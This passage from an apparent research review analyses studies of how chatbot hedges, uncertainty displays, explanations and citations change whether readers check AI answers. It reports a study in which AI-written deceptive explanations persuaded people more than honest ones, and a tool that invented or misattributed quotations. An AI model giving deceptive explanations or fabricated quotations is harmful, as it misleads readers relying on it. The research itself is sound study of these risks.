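Kim and colleagues' data only partly support their conclusion that first-person hedges have stronger effects than impersonal ones. When they compared the two hedged groups directly, the only significant difference was that the first-person group was less willing to use the system again. For individual answers, impersonal hedges lowered agreement more (from 84.7 to 70.9 percent) than first-person hedges did (from 79.5 to 73.4 percent).

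One explanation is that first-person hedges also made people warier of unhedged answers. When an unhedged answer was wrong, people in the first-person group still answered correctly 43.6 percent of the time, compared with 32.8 percent in the impersonal group and 33.0 percent among people who never saw a hedge.

Participants' interpretations of the hedges fit this explanation. In the first-person group, 20.7 percent attributed the uncertainty to the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4 percent in the impersonal group, who more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. A reader who thinks the AI is weak has a reason to doubt everything it writes, unlike one who thinks only that the question is hard.

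This is speculative, because the groups were small and the comparisons weren't planned, but it matters for the design of a checking test. If seeing hedged answers also changes how people treat plain ones, a test that shows each reader both wordings will understate the hedge's effect. Including some readers who see only plain answers, as Kim and colleagues did, would reveal the problem.

An impersonal hedge lowered accuracy from 94.8 to 83.1 percent when the AI was right and raised it from 32.8 to 48.0 percent when the AI was wrong. Hedging raised accuracy overall because half the answers were wrong. If these effects stayed the same for a chatbot that was wrong one time in ten, hedging at random would lower accuracy by about nine percentage points on the hedged answers.

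### Doubt about an answer, a step or a word

A hedge at the start of an answer applies to the whole answer, but most answers contain both reliable and doubtful claims. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether it helps to show which parts are uncertain. They gave 192 people eight yes-or-no medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Each page had links and a Google search panel, and the researchers logged participants' use of both.

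A quarter of the participants saw plain answers. Another quarter saw a bar with a single uncertainty percentage that the model gave for the whole answer. The step-level group saw a diagram linking the main claim to the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.

The word-level group saw the answer's text with some words shaded red. Darker shading meant the model had given that word a lower probability when writing the answer. Models build long words from several pieces, so the researchers averaged the logarithms of the pieces' probabilities, converted the result back to a probability and subtracted it from one. For example, a word with three pieces at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 would get an uncertainty of 38 percent. This number measures uncertainty about wording and only indirectly about facts. When a model's probability is split between "large" and "big", each word gets a lower probability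 even if the claim is certain.

Word-level shading raised agreement with the AI from 67.4 to 73.0 percent, by about the same amount whether the AI was right or wrong. Perhaps people took the unshaded words as approved, which Villavicencio and colleagues call "local reassurance". Some participants used the shading to decide what to look up, while others found it distracting. The shading had no clear effect on searches or link clicks. Like the warm tone in the browser-tracking experiment, it seems to have changed how often people agreed with the chatbot but not how often they checked.

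Step-level display left agreement almost unchanged but reduced checking. Link clicks fell from 55.7 to 31.8 percent and searches from 34.2 to 24.7 percent. People in this group were also less confident in their own final answers than people who saw plain answers (3.96 against 4.25 on a five-point scale). Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people studied the diagram as a kind of internal check instead of looking elsewhere. One participant said they didn't verify because the AI had already summarised the key information.

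A single percentage for the whole answer also lowered people's confidence in their own answers, but it didn't clearly change overall agreement or checking. None of the displays improved accuracy, which was between 61.7 and 65.7 percent in all four groups.

### Fewer searches, but a wider gap

A fall in checking sounds like bad news, and Villavicencio and colleagues present it as a risk. The checking gap gives a more favourable picture. These are the shares of answers for which people searched the web:

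| Display | AI right | AI wrong | Checking gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 26.5% | 33.2% | 6.7 |
| Whole answer | 21.7% | 33.3% | 11.6 |
| Steps | 14.8% | 31.6% | 16.8 |
| Words | 35.4% | 37.2% | 1.8 |

With step-level display, people searched just over half as often as they did with plain answers when the answer was right, and almost as often when it was wrong. Most of the searches they skipped were therefore unnecessary.

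Villavicencio and colleagues give slightly different rates for step-level display in their text (15.7 and 33.9 percent) than in their table. The table above uses their tabulated rates because those cover all four displays, but either pair leads to the same conclusion. Their link clicks can't be broken down by right and wrong answers, because the rates in the text for the two groups average about 16 percent, while the overall rate is 31.8 percent. For plain answers, the tabulated margin of error extends beyond 100 percent, so that column probably isn't a share of answers.

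Step-level display more than doubles the gap compared with plain answers, but judged by expected loss, readers are about as well off with either. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a mistake adds 10 to the loss, and a check adds 1 and catches four errors in five. Counting only searches, the expected loss is 3.97 per answer for both formats, because the time saved almost exactly offsets the few extra errors missed. If a check adds 2, step-level display is slightly better (4.20 against 4.27).

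The difference between the gaps may also be due to chance. The step-level group searched significantly more on wrong answers than on right ones, and the plain-answer group did not, but only a significant interaction between the display and whether the AI was right would show that the gap differed between the groups. Among the measures of checking, Villavicencio and colleagues report such an interaction only for the use of links, not for searches.

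Each group had only 48 people. If their habits varied as much as those of the participants Yazan and colleagues tracked, the margin of error on each group's search rate would be about 11 points either way, larger than the fall from 34.2 to 24.7 percent. The fall in link clicks is big enough to be more convincing, despite the problems with the breakdown.

Each question also came with one fixed answer, so the right and wrong answers belonged to different questions. People may have searched more when the answer was wrong because those questions were harder. This affects the size of every gap in the table, but it matters less when comparing displays, since all four groups saw the same questions.

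It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from showing uncertainty. The step-level group got a diagram of arguments for and against the claim, and nobody saw the same diagram without percentages. People may have searched less because the arguments satisfied them. The percentages were unreliable, since models tend to overstate their confidence and the researchers chose to use the estimates current systems would give. Several participants noticed that the stated certainty didn't match the quality of the answers.

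### Which doubts people follow up

Readers don't treat every sign of doubt as a reason to check. In interviews for *U-Lens* (2026), a study of how people handle uncertainty in long chatbot answers, participants were suspicious of concrete details but also found them easy to look up. When a whole passage seemed doubtful, they rarely checked it claim by claim. They ignored or put off some doubts, especially when little was at stake or checking would take a lot of effort.

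This is roughly what the checking model predicts, since a vague doubt about a long passage raises c without telling the reader what to look for. It may also help explain why a hedge at the start of an answer has a modest effect on checking. Participants wanted the system to put the parts most worth checking first. Neither of the finer displays that Villavicencio and colleagues tested did this. The word-level display marked unlikely words, whether or not they mattered to the answer, and the step-level display left readers to compare the percentages.

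For the herbal supplement, a useful cue would mark the phrase "people who took it reported less anxiety" and identify the missing placebo group as the weak point. The "one small trial" answer already conveys most of this in ordinary prose, without a percentage or a coloured word.

### Highlighting doubtful content or hiding it

A chatbot could also remove the claims it doubts, which would leave the reader with less to check. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) tested this with 148 IBM employees. Participants imagined they were journalists and read four short biographies ChatGPT had written about little-known people. Each biography came with a link to the person's Wikipedia page, which the researchers told them to treat as accurate. On average, 43 percent of the claims in a biography were false.

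One group saw the biographies as written. A second saw the false claims highlighted in orange, and a third saw the true ones highlighted in blue. A fourth saw a mark wherever a false claim had been cut. A fifth saw the false claims reworded to be vague enough to be true, so that "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s". Human reviewers had already labelled each claim, so the highlights and cuts were far more accurate than a real system could produce.

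People opened Wikipedia for 58 percent of the plain biographies and 37 percent of those with false claims highlighted. In the other three groups, the figure was between 56 and 60 percent. The 21-point drop is in the same direction as the effect of step-level display and could have the same explanation, that people treat the highlights as a check somebody else has already made. But Do and Geyer found no significant difference between the groups. The plain and highlighted groups each had fewer than 30 people, so the margin of error on the drop is about 23 points either way.

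After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct. They were right 66 percent of the time with orange highlights, 78 percent with plain biographies, 86 percent when the false claims had been cut and 90 percent when they had been made vague. The only significant differences were between the highlighted biographies and those with false claims cut or made vague. Participants couldn't be misled by false claims that were no longer on the page. The poor result for highlights is harder to explain, because the orange text marked almost exactly the claims they should have rejected.

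Cutting and blurring also made people rate the system as more trustworthy (3.87 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.22 for plain biographies). Do and Geyer see this as an advantage, at least when the system deserves the trust, but they warn against applying their findings to flawed systems or high-stakes decisions.

The blurred version is the most awkward of the five for honesty. Everything in it is true and readers do well with it, but they can't tell from it that the system had a specific claim and lost confidence in it. The "clinical research" answer is similarly vague. A measure based only on trust or accuracy could reward both. To tell them apart, a tester would have to know what the system believed and whether the missing detail would have changed what the reader did. Marking where the researchers had cut a claim is more candid, and it didn't seem to reduce trust.

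### What readers take stated confidence to mean

All these experiments gave people signals that were random, poorly calibrated or unrealistically accurate. Ideally, a real chatbot would express doubt in proportion to its chance of being wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, using multiple-choice and short-answer questions.

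In a study summarized by UC Irvine (2025), people overestimated a model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people estimated its accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The summary calls the shortfalls in these two abilities the calibration gap and the discrimination gap.

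This is the best evidence here that honest wording could widen the checking gap, because readers can check wrong answers selectively only if they have some idea which ones are wrong. But Steyvers and colleagues measured what people believed, not whether they checked. A reader who correctly suspects that an answer is wrong may still do nothing about it, or may reject it without looking anything up.

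Length can also confound a test. The "one small trial" answer is longer than the "clinical research" answer, so a tester who compares them may partly be measuring the effect of length. Here the added words describe weaknesses, so they probably lower confidence. But if a model buried the same caveats in five paragraphs of fluent explanation, they might lose most of their effect.

Models may not use words of doubt as readers expect. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) compares how models and people use markers such as "possible" and "likely", and describes the two as diverging. In an invented example, a model writes "likely" for claims that are right half the time, but readers take the word to mean right four times in five. They will check too little, even though the model has consistently signalled its doubt. A doubt-based score would pick up this kind of mismatch, but it wouldn't show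 a tester whether to retrain the model or explain its vocabulary to readers.

Readers can also misjudge why a system hedges. Most participants in the hedging experiment thought the AI could not answer the question well, for example because it had found conflicting sources. A few thought it was protecting itself from blame, trying to appear thoughtful or following a rule about medical advice. Someone who takes a hedge for a legal precaution learns nothing about the claim from it and has no new reason to check. More people may read hedges as legal precautions now than in 2023, because they have seen many more of them, but none of these studies followed readers over time.

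### Standing disclaimers

The most familiar expression of doubt is the line some chatbots show beneath every conversation, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Villavicencio and colleagues point out that people often accept wrong answers despite such warnings. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Metzger and others, which found that disclaimers about a model's limitations can reduce excessive trust. Do and Geyer doubt that warning people about possible errors is enough to make them check, but they tested marks on individual claims rather than a general notice.

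None of this evidence shows how a standing disclaimer affects checking. In chat transcripts, users were somewhat more likely to ask for evidence after a chatbot suggested verifying something, but each suggestion was about a particular answer.

The reader of the "clinical research" answer saw a 5 percent chance that the supplement was useless. Under the checking model, a check is worthwhile in that example only when the chance is above 10 percent. A disclaimer that doubled the reader's estimate would bring them to that threshold, but it would also make them more suspicious of every correct answer in the same conversation, because the same disclaimer appears under those too. A doubt-based score should therefore give it little or no credit.

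The notice "Check important info" at least directs readers' attention to the stakes, which they usually know better than the chatbot does. That could help them choose which answers to check, even if the notice doesn't indicate where the errors are. A tester could find out by showing the notice to a random half of a group of regular users for some weeks, then giving both halves a mix of trivial and serious questions. The weeks of exposure matter because people probably pay more attention to the notice when they first read it than after seeing it every day for a year.

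## How explanations, sources and links change checking

Chatbots usually add supporting details to their answers, and often links. Researchers call these details an explanation, even when the details don't describe how the model reached its answer. Explanations and links can lead people to check an answer more or less.

Explanations, sources and links can make a check easier, which lowers c or raises d in the checking model. They can also reassure the reader at the same time, which lowers q and makes a check seem pointless. In the supplement example, a link and a note about what to look for made a $2 check worth $8 to a reader who saw a 5 percent chance that the supplement was useless. If seeing the link lowers that estimate to 1 percent, the check is worth only $1.60, less than it costs, and the reader sensibly doesn't click.

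A link to a source can make an answer easier to check, or it can reassure readers so that they don't check. Both effects should lead people to accept more right answers, because checking confirms a right answer and reassurance makes checking seem unnecessary. The effects differ for wrong answers. If the link mainly makes checking easier, more people check and fewer accept the wrong answer, while the opposite happens if it mainly reassures them. The checking gap, which is the difference between how often people check wrong and right answers, may stay the same in both cases, since readers who can't spot errors beforehand will check both about equally often.

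Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps people make better decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer, and that most explanations don't. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the benefit. In their experiments, an AI suggested routes through mazes, and explanations reduced overreliance when they made a hard maze much easier to check. But a route drawn on a maze is far easier to verify by eye than a paragraph about a clinical trial.

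### Explanations and sources compared

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and sources separately and together. For each of eight factual questions with two possible answers, 308 participants read a response from a fictional AI system called Theta and then gave their own answer. Each participant saw all eight combinations of a right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without three links. The researchers assigned the combinations to questions at random, so harder questions were no more likely than easier ones to come with wrong answers.

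ChatGPT wrote the explanations. The links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

| | Neither | Explanation | Links | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a right answer | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with a wrong answer | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
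| Opened a link, right answer | – | – | 28.2% | 25.0% |
| Opened a link, wrong answer | – | – | 27.9% | 22.1% |
| Wrote a follow-up question, right answer | 71.4% | 28.2% | 34.4% | 12.7% |
| Wrote a follow-up question, wrong answer | 65.3% | 27.6% | 47.1% | 25.6% |
| Minutes spent, right answer | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| Minutes spent, wrong answer | 0.89 | 1.05 | 1.39 | 1.44 |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, which is consistent with explanations reassuring people. Links lowered agreement with wrong answers by ten points and raised agreement with right ones by six, which is consistent with links making answers easier to check. The six-point rise alone could be due to chance, but the difference between the links' effects on right and wrong answers was statistically significant.

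When no support was given, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. The researchers took the questions from books of surprising facts and kept only those that fewer than half the people in a pilot got right, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

On average, people were right 52.6 percent of the time with links alone, 51.5 percent with links and an explanation, 47.7 percent with an explanation alone and 44.5 percent with neither. Links alone did best because Theta was wrong half the time. If the effects stayed the same for a more accurate system, adding an explanation to the links would make people right more often once the system was right more than about 57 percent of the time. Most current chatbots are well above that on ordinary questions, so the results don't show that chatbots should stop giving explanations.

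### Equal clicks but more follow-up questions

If a check means opening a link, the checking gap in these data is close to zero. With links alone, people opened one for 27.9 percent of wrong answers and 28.2 percent of right ones. The links still made people less likely to accept wrong answers. A tester who measured only the gap in clicks would miss this benefit, because it came from what people learned and not from skill at choosing which answers to check.

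Participants were more selective in asking follow-up questions. With links alone, they wrote one for 47.1 percent of wrong answers and 34.4 percent of right ones. With neither links nor an explanation, the rate was about six points higher for right answers. A follow-up question isn't always a check, since satisfied readers may also be curious, and participants never saw a reply. Still, some readers probably learned enough from the links to see that the answer needed more work. Links also added about half a minute to the time spent on wrong answers and about 11 seconds to the time spent on right ones.

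Most participants (189 of 308) opened no links, and 45 opened at least one for each of the four answers that had them. Explanations may have discouraged clicking slightly, but the difference could be due to chance. In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people described their thoughts on a video call while using ChatGPT. They opened sources 63.8 percent of the time, compared with 25.8 percent in the experiment, perhaps because a researcher was watching.

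Links may also have affected people who didn't open them. When the answer was wrong, 19.5 percent of responses were correct without links, compared with 24.2 percent when people had links but opened none. This difference may be chance, but 29 participants wrote that they had rejected answers because there were no sources. In an experiment where half the answers have links, a missing link can look like a warning. If a chatbot attached links to every answer, readers wouldn't see that contrast, so the links might help them less than these results suggest.

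### Contradictions and faulty logic

Twelve of the explanations that Kim and colleagues used supported a wrong answer, and three of those were self-contradictory. In one, the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil was followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half.

People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7 percent of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, and 83.3 percent when the explanation was consistent. They didn't open links significantly more often when there was a contradiction. Readers can compare two numbers in the same paragraph with little effort, and click logs don't record it. But the contradictions arose by accident in only three questions, which may have been easier for other reasons. If newer models contradict themselves less often when they are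 wrong, readers will have fewer chances to make this kind of check.

An explanation can also be consistent but badly argued. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, collected 23,840 ratings from 1,192 people, about half of whom rated news headlines and the rest trivia. Each participant rated how true 20 statements seemed on a five-point scale. After each rating, they saw an AI system's verdict of "true" or "false" and could change their rating. Half the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3.

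*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), the published version, covers only the headlines, with 11,780 ratings from 589 people. Wrong verdicts without explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72.

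Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest that novelty or emotional content may be responsible. A simpler possibility is that people who already believe a true headline can't change their rating much when an honest system confirms it.

The researchers also examined whether explanations were logically valid, meaning that if the explanation were true, the verdict would have to be right. For example, if a false headline reports that a city has banned bicycles, "The council has outlawed cycling on every street" would be a valid explanation, even though it is untrue. "The council has criticised cyclists" would be invalid, because it could be true without any ban.

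Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation was logically invalid than when it was valid. Danry and colleagues take this as a sign that some people noticed the faulty logic, and recommend teaching people to spot it. But belief in true headlines was also lower with invalid explanations, by 0.31 points, although this difference was not statistically significant. The deceptive explanations argued that these headlines were false, so the invalid ones were, if anything, more misleading. Perhaps faulty logic made people doubt the headline whether the explanation argued for or against it.

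The trivia labels are also questionable. In one example, the 2024 version labels "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange.

The experiment measured what people believed, not whether they looked anything up. It bears on checking because an explanation lets readers test the argument but not the facts it starts from. A reader can't find the error in "The council has outlawed cycling on every street" by checking its logic. They need to see the council's decision.

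### Full articles, passages and explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether showing people the source works better than giving them an explanation. In their March 2026 study, 162 people judged details, such as where a study took place or what it found, that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. On average, 30 percent of the details were wrong. One group could open the full article, a second saw the three paragraphs that a standard search method ranked closest in wording to the answer, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

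Accuracy was 85.7 percent with the article, 83.1 percent with the passages and 80.8 percent with explanations, and the differences were not statistically significant. But the three groups made different kinds of mistakes. The table shows mistakes per 100 answers, calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates on the assumption that exactly 30 of the answers were wrong.

| Material | Seconds per answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
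|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 8 | 6 |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 6 | 11 |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 18 | 1 |

People given explanations were the fastest, but they caught only about 40 percent of the wrong answers, compared with about 74 percent for people given the article and 81 percent for people given the passages. They also trusted the system that had extracted the details more, rating their trust at 5.4 on a seven-point scale, against 4.1 and 4.3 in the other two groups.

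With the passages instead of explanations, listeners accepted about 12 fewer wrong answers and rejected about 10 more correct ones per 100 answers. The passages are therefore better when acting on an error is much worse than losing a correct answer, as with drug doses. They probably aren't worth the extra time for a list of films to watch.

The differences were clearest for answers that summarised or combined information. People judged simple details, such as a location, about equally accurately with all three kinds of material. For the more complex answers, they were most accurate with the full article and least accurate with explanations, with passages in between. A three-paragraph passage may leave out something that a summary depends on, which could also explain why people with passages rejected more correct answers. These comparisons were exploratory and need repeating.

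The explanations did poorly partly because of how the researchers designed them. They asked the language model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. They told participants that a different AI would "check the answer" and explain whether it was correct. Someone who believes a second system has checked an answer has a good reason to accept it. Explanations that gave the case for and against each answer might have worked better.

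The study can't show how often people would choose to check, because Irons and colleagues left out articles for which participants had mostly skipped the supporting material, and replaced participants who did this repeatedly. They measured something closer to c, the effort of a check, and d, the chance that it catches an error. The passages did well on both. Compared with the full article, explanations cut both the effort and the share of errors caught almost in half.

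### Links to exact quotations

A chatbot can make a source quicker to check by linking each quotation to the passage it came from. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, built such a tool for people who write stories about climate change. It drew on 162 research documents and underlined each quotation in green, yellow or red, depending on how closely the wording matched the source. Clicking a quotation opened the document at the right passage.

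The researchers had 26 professionals develop scripts for 20 minutes with this tool and 20 minutes with a plainer version, where quotations weren't underlined or clickable but numbered badges still opened the source documents. People held the mouse over a citation an average of 21.35 times with the tool, compared with 3.46 times with the plainer version. Xu and colleagues describe this as increased engagement with verification.

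Most of the rise comes from adding more things to hover over. Of the 555 hovers with the new tool, 525 were on the underlines, which the plainer version didn't have. The other 30 were on the badges, about 1.15 per person, down from 3.46. People opened an average of 2.58 source documents, up from 1.77, but that difference could be chance. Visits of less than 30 seconds became more common, as one would expect if people could go straight to a quotation.

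The colours did seem to direct people's attention. Among the 18 people who hovered over both kinds of underline, doubtful quotations got an average of 3.24 hovers each, compared with 0.86 for closely matched ones. The researchers reviewed the 84 quotations, out of 1,340, that were marked yellow or red and found that 79 were faulty. The tool had invented 37 of them, attributed 36 to the wrong source and paraphrased six. So the tool helped people notice quotations that needed checking, but it isn't clear that they opened many more documents. Xu and colleagues didn't measure whether the finished scripts were more accurate.

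An exact quotation can still mislead. "People who took it reported less anxiety" could come word for word from the supplement trial, and the tool would underline it in green. The underlining wouldn't show that the trial had no placebo group, because the answer doesn't mention this.

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, also tried to address omissions. Their interface splits an answer and its source papers into claims, matches them with evidence, and shows which of the answer's claims lack support and which of the papers' claims the answer left out. In principle, it could show a reader that the trial had no placebo group.

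Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested the interface with 26 researchers, who edited AI-written text using either the new interface or ordinary citations. Participants trusted the AI less with the new interface, but they didn't change its text significantly more, and they still had to do most of the work of correcting it. The team attributes the lack of extra editing to time pressure and the mental effort of the task, since participants found the added detail useful but cluttered.

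Overall, these studies support the argument that explanations help when they make checking easy, if "easy" means that a short check finds errors, not just that the text is quick to read. Retrieved passages and visible contradictions make checking easy in this sense, but fluent explanations mostly don't. Even an easy check isn't enough if people see no need for it. Most participants in the experiment on explanations and links never opened a page that was one click away, which fits the cost-benefit version of the argument.

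### Shown, opened and found to support the claim

People who never open a citation may still trust an answer more because it has one. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated how much they trusted the answers. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations related to the answer, and others got citations chosen at random from those for other people's questions.

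Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and that five citations raised trust no more than one did. Even random citations increased trust, although less than related ones. People checked the citations for 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8 percent), and 83 of the 197 people who saw citations checked at least once. When people checked a random citation, their average trust was 7.55 out of 10, about the same as the 7.73 for answers without citations.

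People who checked also tended to trust the answers less. The researchers interpret this using the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means monitoring them less. But as in the browser-tracking experiment, people rated their trust after they had the chance to check, so checking may have lowered their trust.

A "check" in this experiment meant holding the mouse over a number to see a web address. The address may show that the source is a shop or has nothing to do with the question, but seeing it is less than reading the page. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) recorded hovering and clicking separately while 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Both rates were below 25 percent for every chatbot. With ChatGPT, students hovered over about 22 percent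 of references and clicked about 12 percent, so counting hovers as checks would give almost twice as much checking as counting clicks.

Opening a source also helps only if the reader can tell whether it supports the claim. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park ran a pilot with six people and attached either a relevant or an unrelated source to each answer. After opening the source, people accepted 57.8 percent of answers with a relevant source and 16.1 percent of those with an unrelated one. They also opened sources more often when the answer began with a hedge (70 percent, compared with 30 percent for plain answers). Six people are too few to estimate the size of either effect.

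The figures are also odd. Combined with the overall acceptance rates, they imply that people who didn't open the source accepted nearly all the answers with unrelated sources but only about 62 percent of those with relevant ones, even though they hadn't seen which sources were relevant. Treating rejection as success is also a problem, because half the answers with each kind of source were right. Someone who rejected every answer with an unrelated source would have rejected as many right answers as wrong ones. An unrelated source is a reason to look elsewhere, which this experiment didn't allow.

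A score therefore needs separate records of whether the chatbot showed a source, whether the reader opened it, whether the page supported the claim, and what the reader concluded. In the results from Kim and colleagues, for every 100 wrong answers with links, people opened a link for 25 and then gave the right answer for about nine. A tester could describe the same links as 100 percent available, 25 percent used or 9 percent successful. Even 9 percent overstates how much the links helped, since some of those people would have been right without clicking.

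Researchers can collect records of checking more easily by keeping the evidence on the page. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants clicked boxes to reveal evidence, so the researchers controlled what it contained and could see who opened it. As usual, this method misses searches made elsewhere.

Someone also has to judge whether the evidence supports the claim. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores the pages that AI systems cite on qualities such as relevance, accuracy, freshness and site reputation. A page can do well on all of these and still not support the sentence that cites it. Many answers mention research without linking to any, so there is no linked page to judge.

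The page also has to support what the reader takes away from the answer. A tester who compares the supplement trial only with the words of the "clinical research" answer would mark the claim as supported, even if the reader opened the page, saw that the trial had no placebo group and decided not to buy the supplement.

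## Whether checking leads readers to the right answer

A checking score gives a chatbot credit when readers look something up, on the assumption that doing so tends to catch errors. In the checking model, d is the chance that a check catches an error. The invented examples use 0.5 or 0.8 for d, but real values can be much lower, and some checks leave readers worse informed.

### Searching the web for false news

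Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, ran five experiments on how searching online affects people's judgments of news stories. They used popular articles from mainstream and low-quality outlets, which participants in four of the experiments saw within about three days of publication. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and the researchers treated their most common verdict as the truth. The table shows, in percentage points, how much searching raised the share of people who rated a story as true.

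| Experiment | False or misleading stories | True stories |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Some people encouraged to search, others not | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (could be chance) |
| 3. As 2, with stories several months old | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. As 2, with COVID-19 stories | +6.7 | +3.0 (could be chance) |
| 5. Some people required to use Google, others not | +10.7 | +15 |

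In the first four experiments, searching raised belief in false stories by 18 to 22 percent in relative terms. It also raised belief in true stories, so part of its effect was to make people more likely to believe whatever they had looked up. But in experiments 2 to 4, the estimated rise was larger for false stories than for true ones.

Experiment 2 comes closest to measuring d. Of the people who at first believed a false story, 5.8 percent changed their rating to false after searching. Of those who had correctly rated it false, 17.6 percent changed to true. The 5.8 percent probably underestimates d, because the researchers couldn't confirm that everyone searched, and people may have wanted to stick to the answer they had just given. The checking model leaves out the harm to readers who would have dismissed a false claim but believe it after looking it up.

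Aslett and colleagues think the cause is what search engines return. Low-quality sites copy each other's stories, and reliable outlets often don't cover those stories, so a search can turn up several pages that seem to confirm a falsehood. In experiment 5, a browser plug-in recorded the top ten Google results. Among people who searched about false stories, 38 percent saw at least one unreliable site, compared with 15 percent for true stories. Belief in false stories rose among people who got at least a tenth of their results from unreliable sites, but not among people who saw only very reliable ones. The experiment didn't randomize the quality of the results, so these findings fit the explanation but don't prove it.

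The wording of a search also seems to have made a difference. When people pasted in a false story's headline or web address, 77 percent of searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21 percent of other searches. One story claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included both words, 63 percent returned at least one unreliable site, while none of those with "famine" but not "engineered" did.

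A chatbot's wording could therefore affect d as well as q. Someone who pastes "people who took it reported less anxiety" into a search engine will probably find shops that quote the same trial. The "one small trial" answer includes the word "placebo", and searching for that word with the supplement's name gives the reader a better chance of finding the problem.

Newly published false news is close to the worst case for a web search, and these experiments ran between 2019 and 2021, before search engines put AI summaries above the results. By contrast, in *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after an internet search than before it (1.9 against 2.2 on the study's index). They had already rated the videos low before searching, which may have affected what they looked for.

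### What a low d does to the score

The table uses the wordings from the earlier invented example, where a fifth of claims are wrong, acting on a wrong claim brings a loss of 10, and a check brings a loss of 1. It compares the expected loss when checks catch 80 percent of errors with the expected loss when they catch 5.8 percent.

| Wording | Loss, d = 0.8 | Loss, d = 0.058 |
|---|---|---|
| Selective | 0.96 | 2.15 |
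| Always hedged | 1.46 | 2.80 |
| Neutral | 1.82 | 2.27 |
| Always confident | 1.94 | 2.09 |
| Nobody checks anything | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With the low d, no check is worthwhile, because even when a claim is certain to be wrong, checking it prevents an average loss of only 0.58 and adds a loss of 1. Selective wording still has its checking gap of 0.7, and a tester who looked only at the gap would rank it far ahead of the others, but its readers would do better if they never checked. Selective wording is better than no checking only if d is above 0.15, and hedging everything is better only if d is above 0.5. These figures also understate the losses from checking, because they leave out readers who come to believe a false claim by searching.

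The studies of links and source passages suggest that d is usually higher than 0.058. When Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave people links, about 36 percent of those who opened one for a wrong answer then answered correctly. Irons and colleagues showed people the relevant passages, and those people rejected about 81 percent of wrong answers. Both figures overstate how much the sources helped, because some of those readers would have been right anyway. Still, they suggest that readers do much better when the right page is in front of them than when they have to find it.

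### Fact-checks from an AI

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested checks that required no searching. They asked 1,049 Americans which of 40 political headlines they believed. One group saw only the headlines, a second saw ChatGPT's opinion below each one, a third could reveal that opinion with a click, and a fourth saw fact-checks written by a person. Half the headlines were true. ChatGPT judged them as follows:

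| ChatGPT's opinion | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 points. ChatGPT's opinions made no clear difference, whether people had to see them (a drop of 4.5 points, which could be chance) or could choose to see them (a drop of 0.3 points).

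ChatGPT did some harm when it was wrong or unsure. People who had to see its opinions were 12.8 points less likely to believe the true headlines it called false. They were also 9.1 points more likely to believe the false headlines it was unsure about, perhaps because they took replies such as "It is possible that..." as mild support. Yet their belief in the 18 false headlines it labelled correctly didn't clearly change.

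ChatGPT's opinions contained more information than participants got out of them. Someone who disbelieved every headline ChatGPT called false and believed the rest would have judged 34 of the 40 correctly. But participants had no way of knowing that the headlines ChatGPT was unsure about were usually true. So d depends on both how good a source is and whether readers can interpret it.

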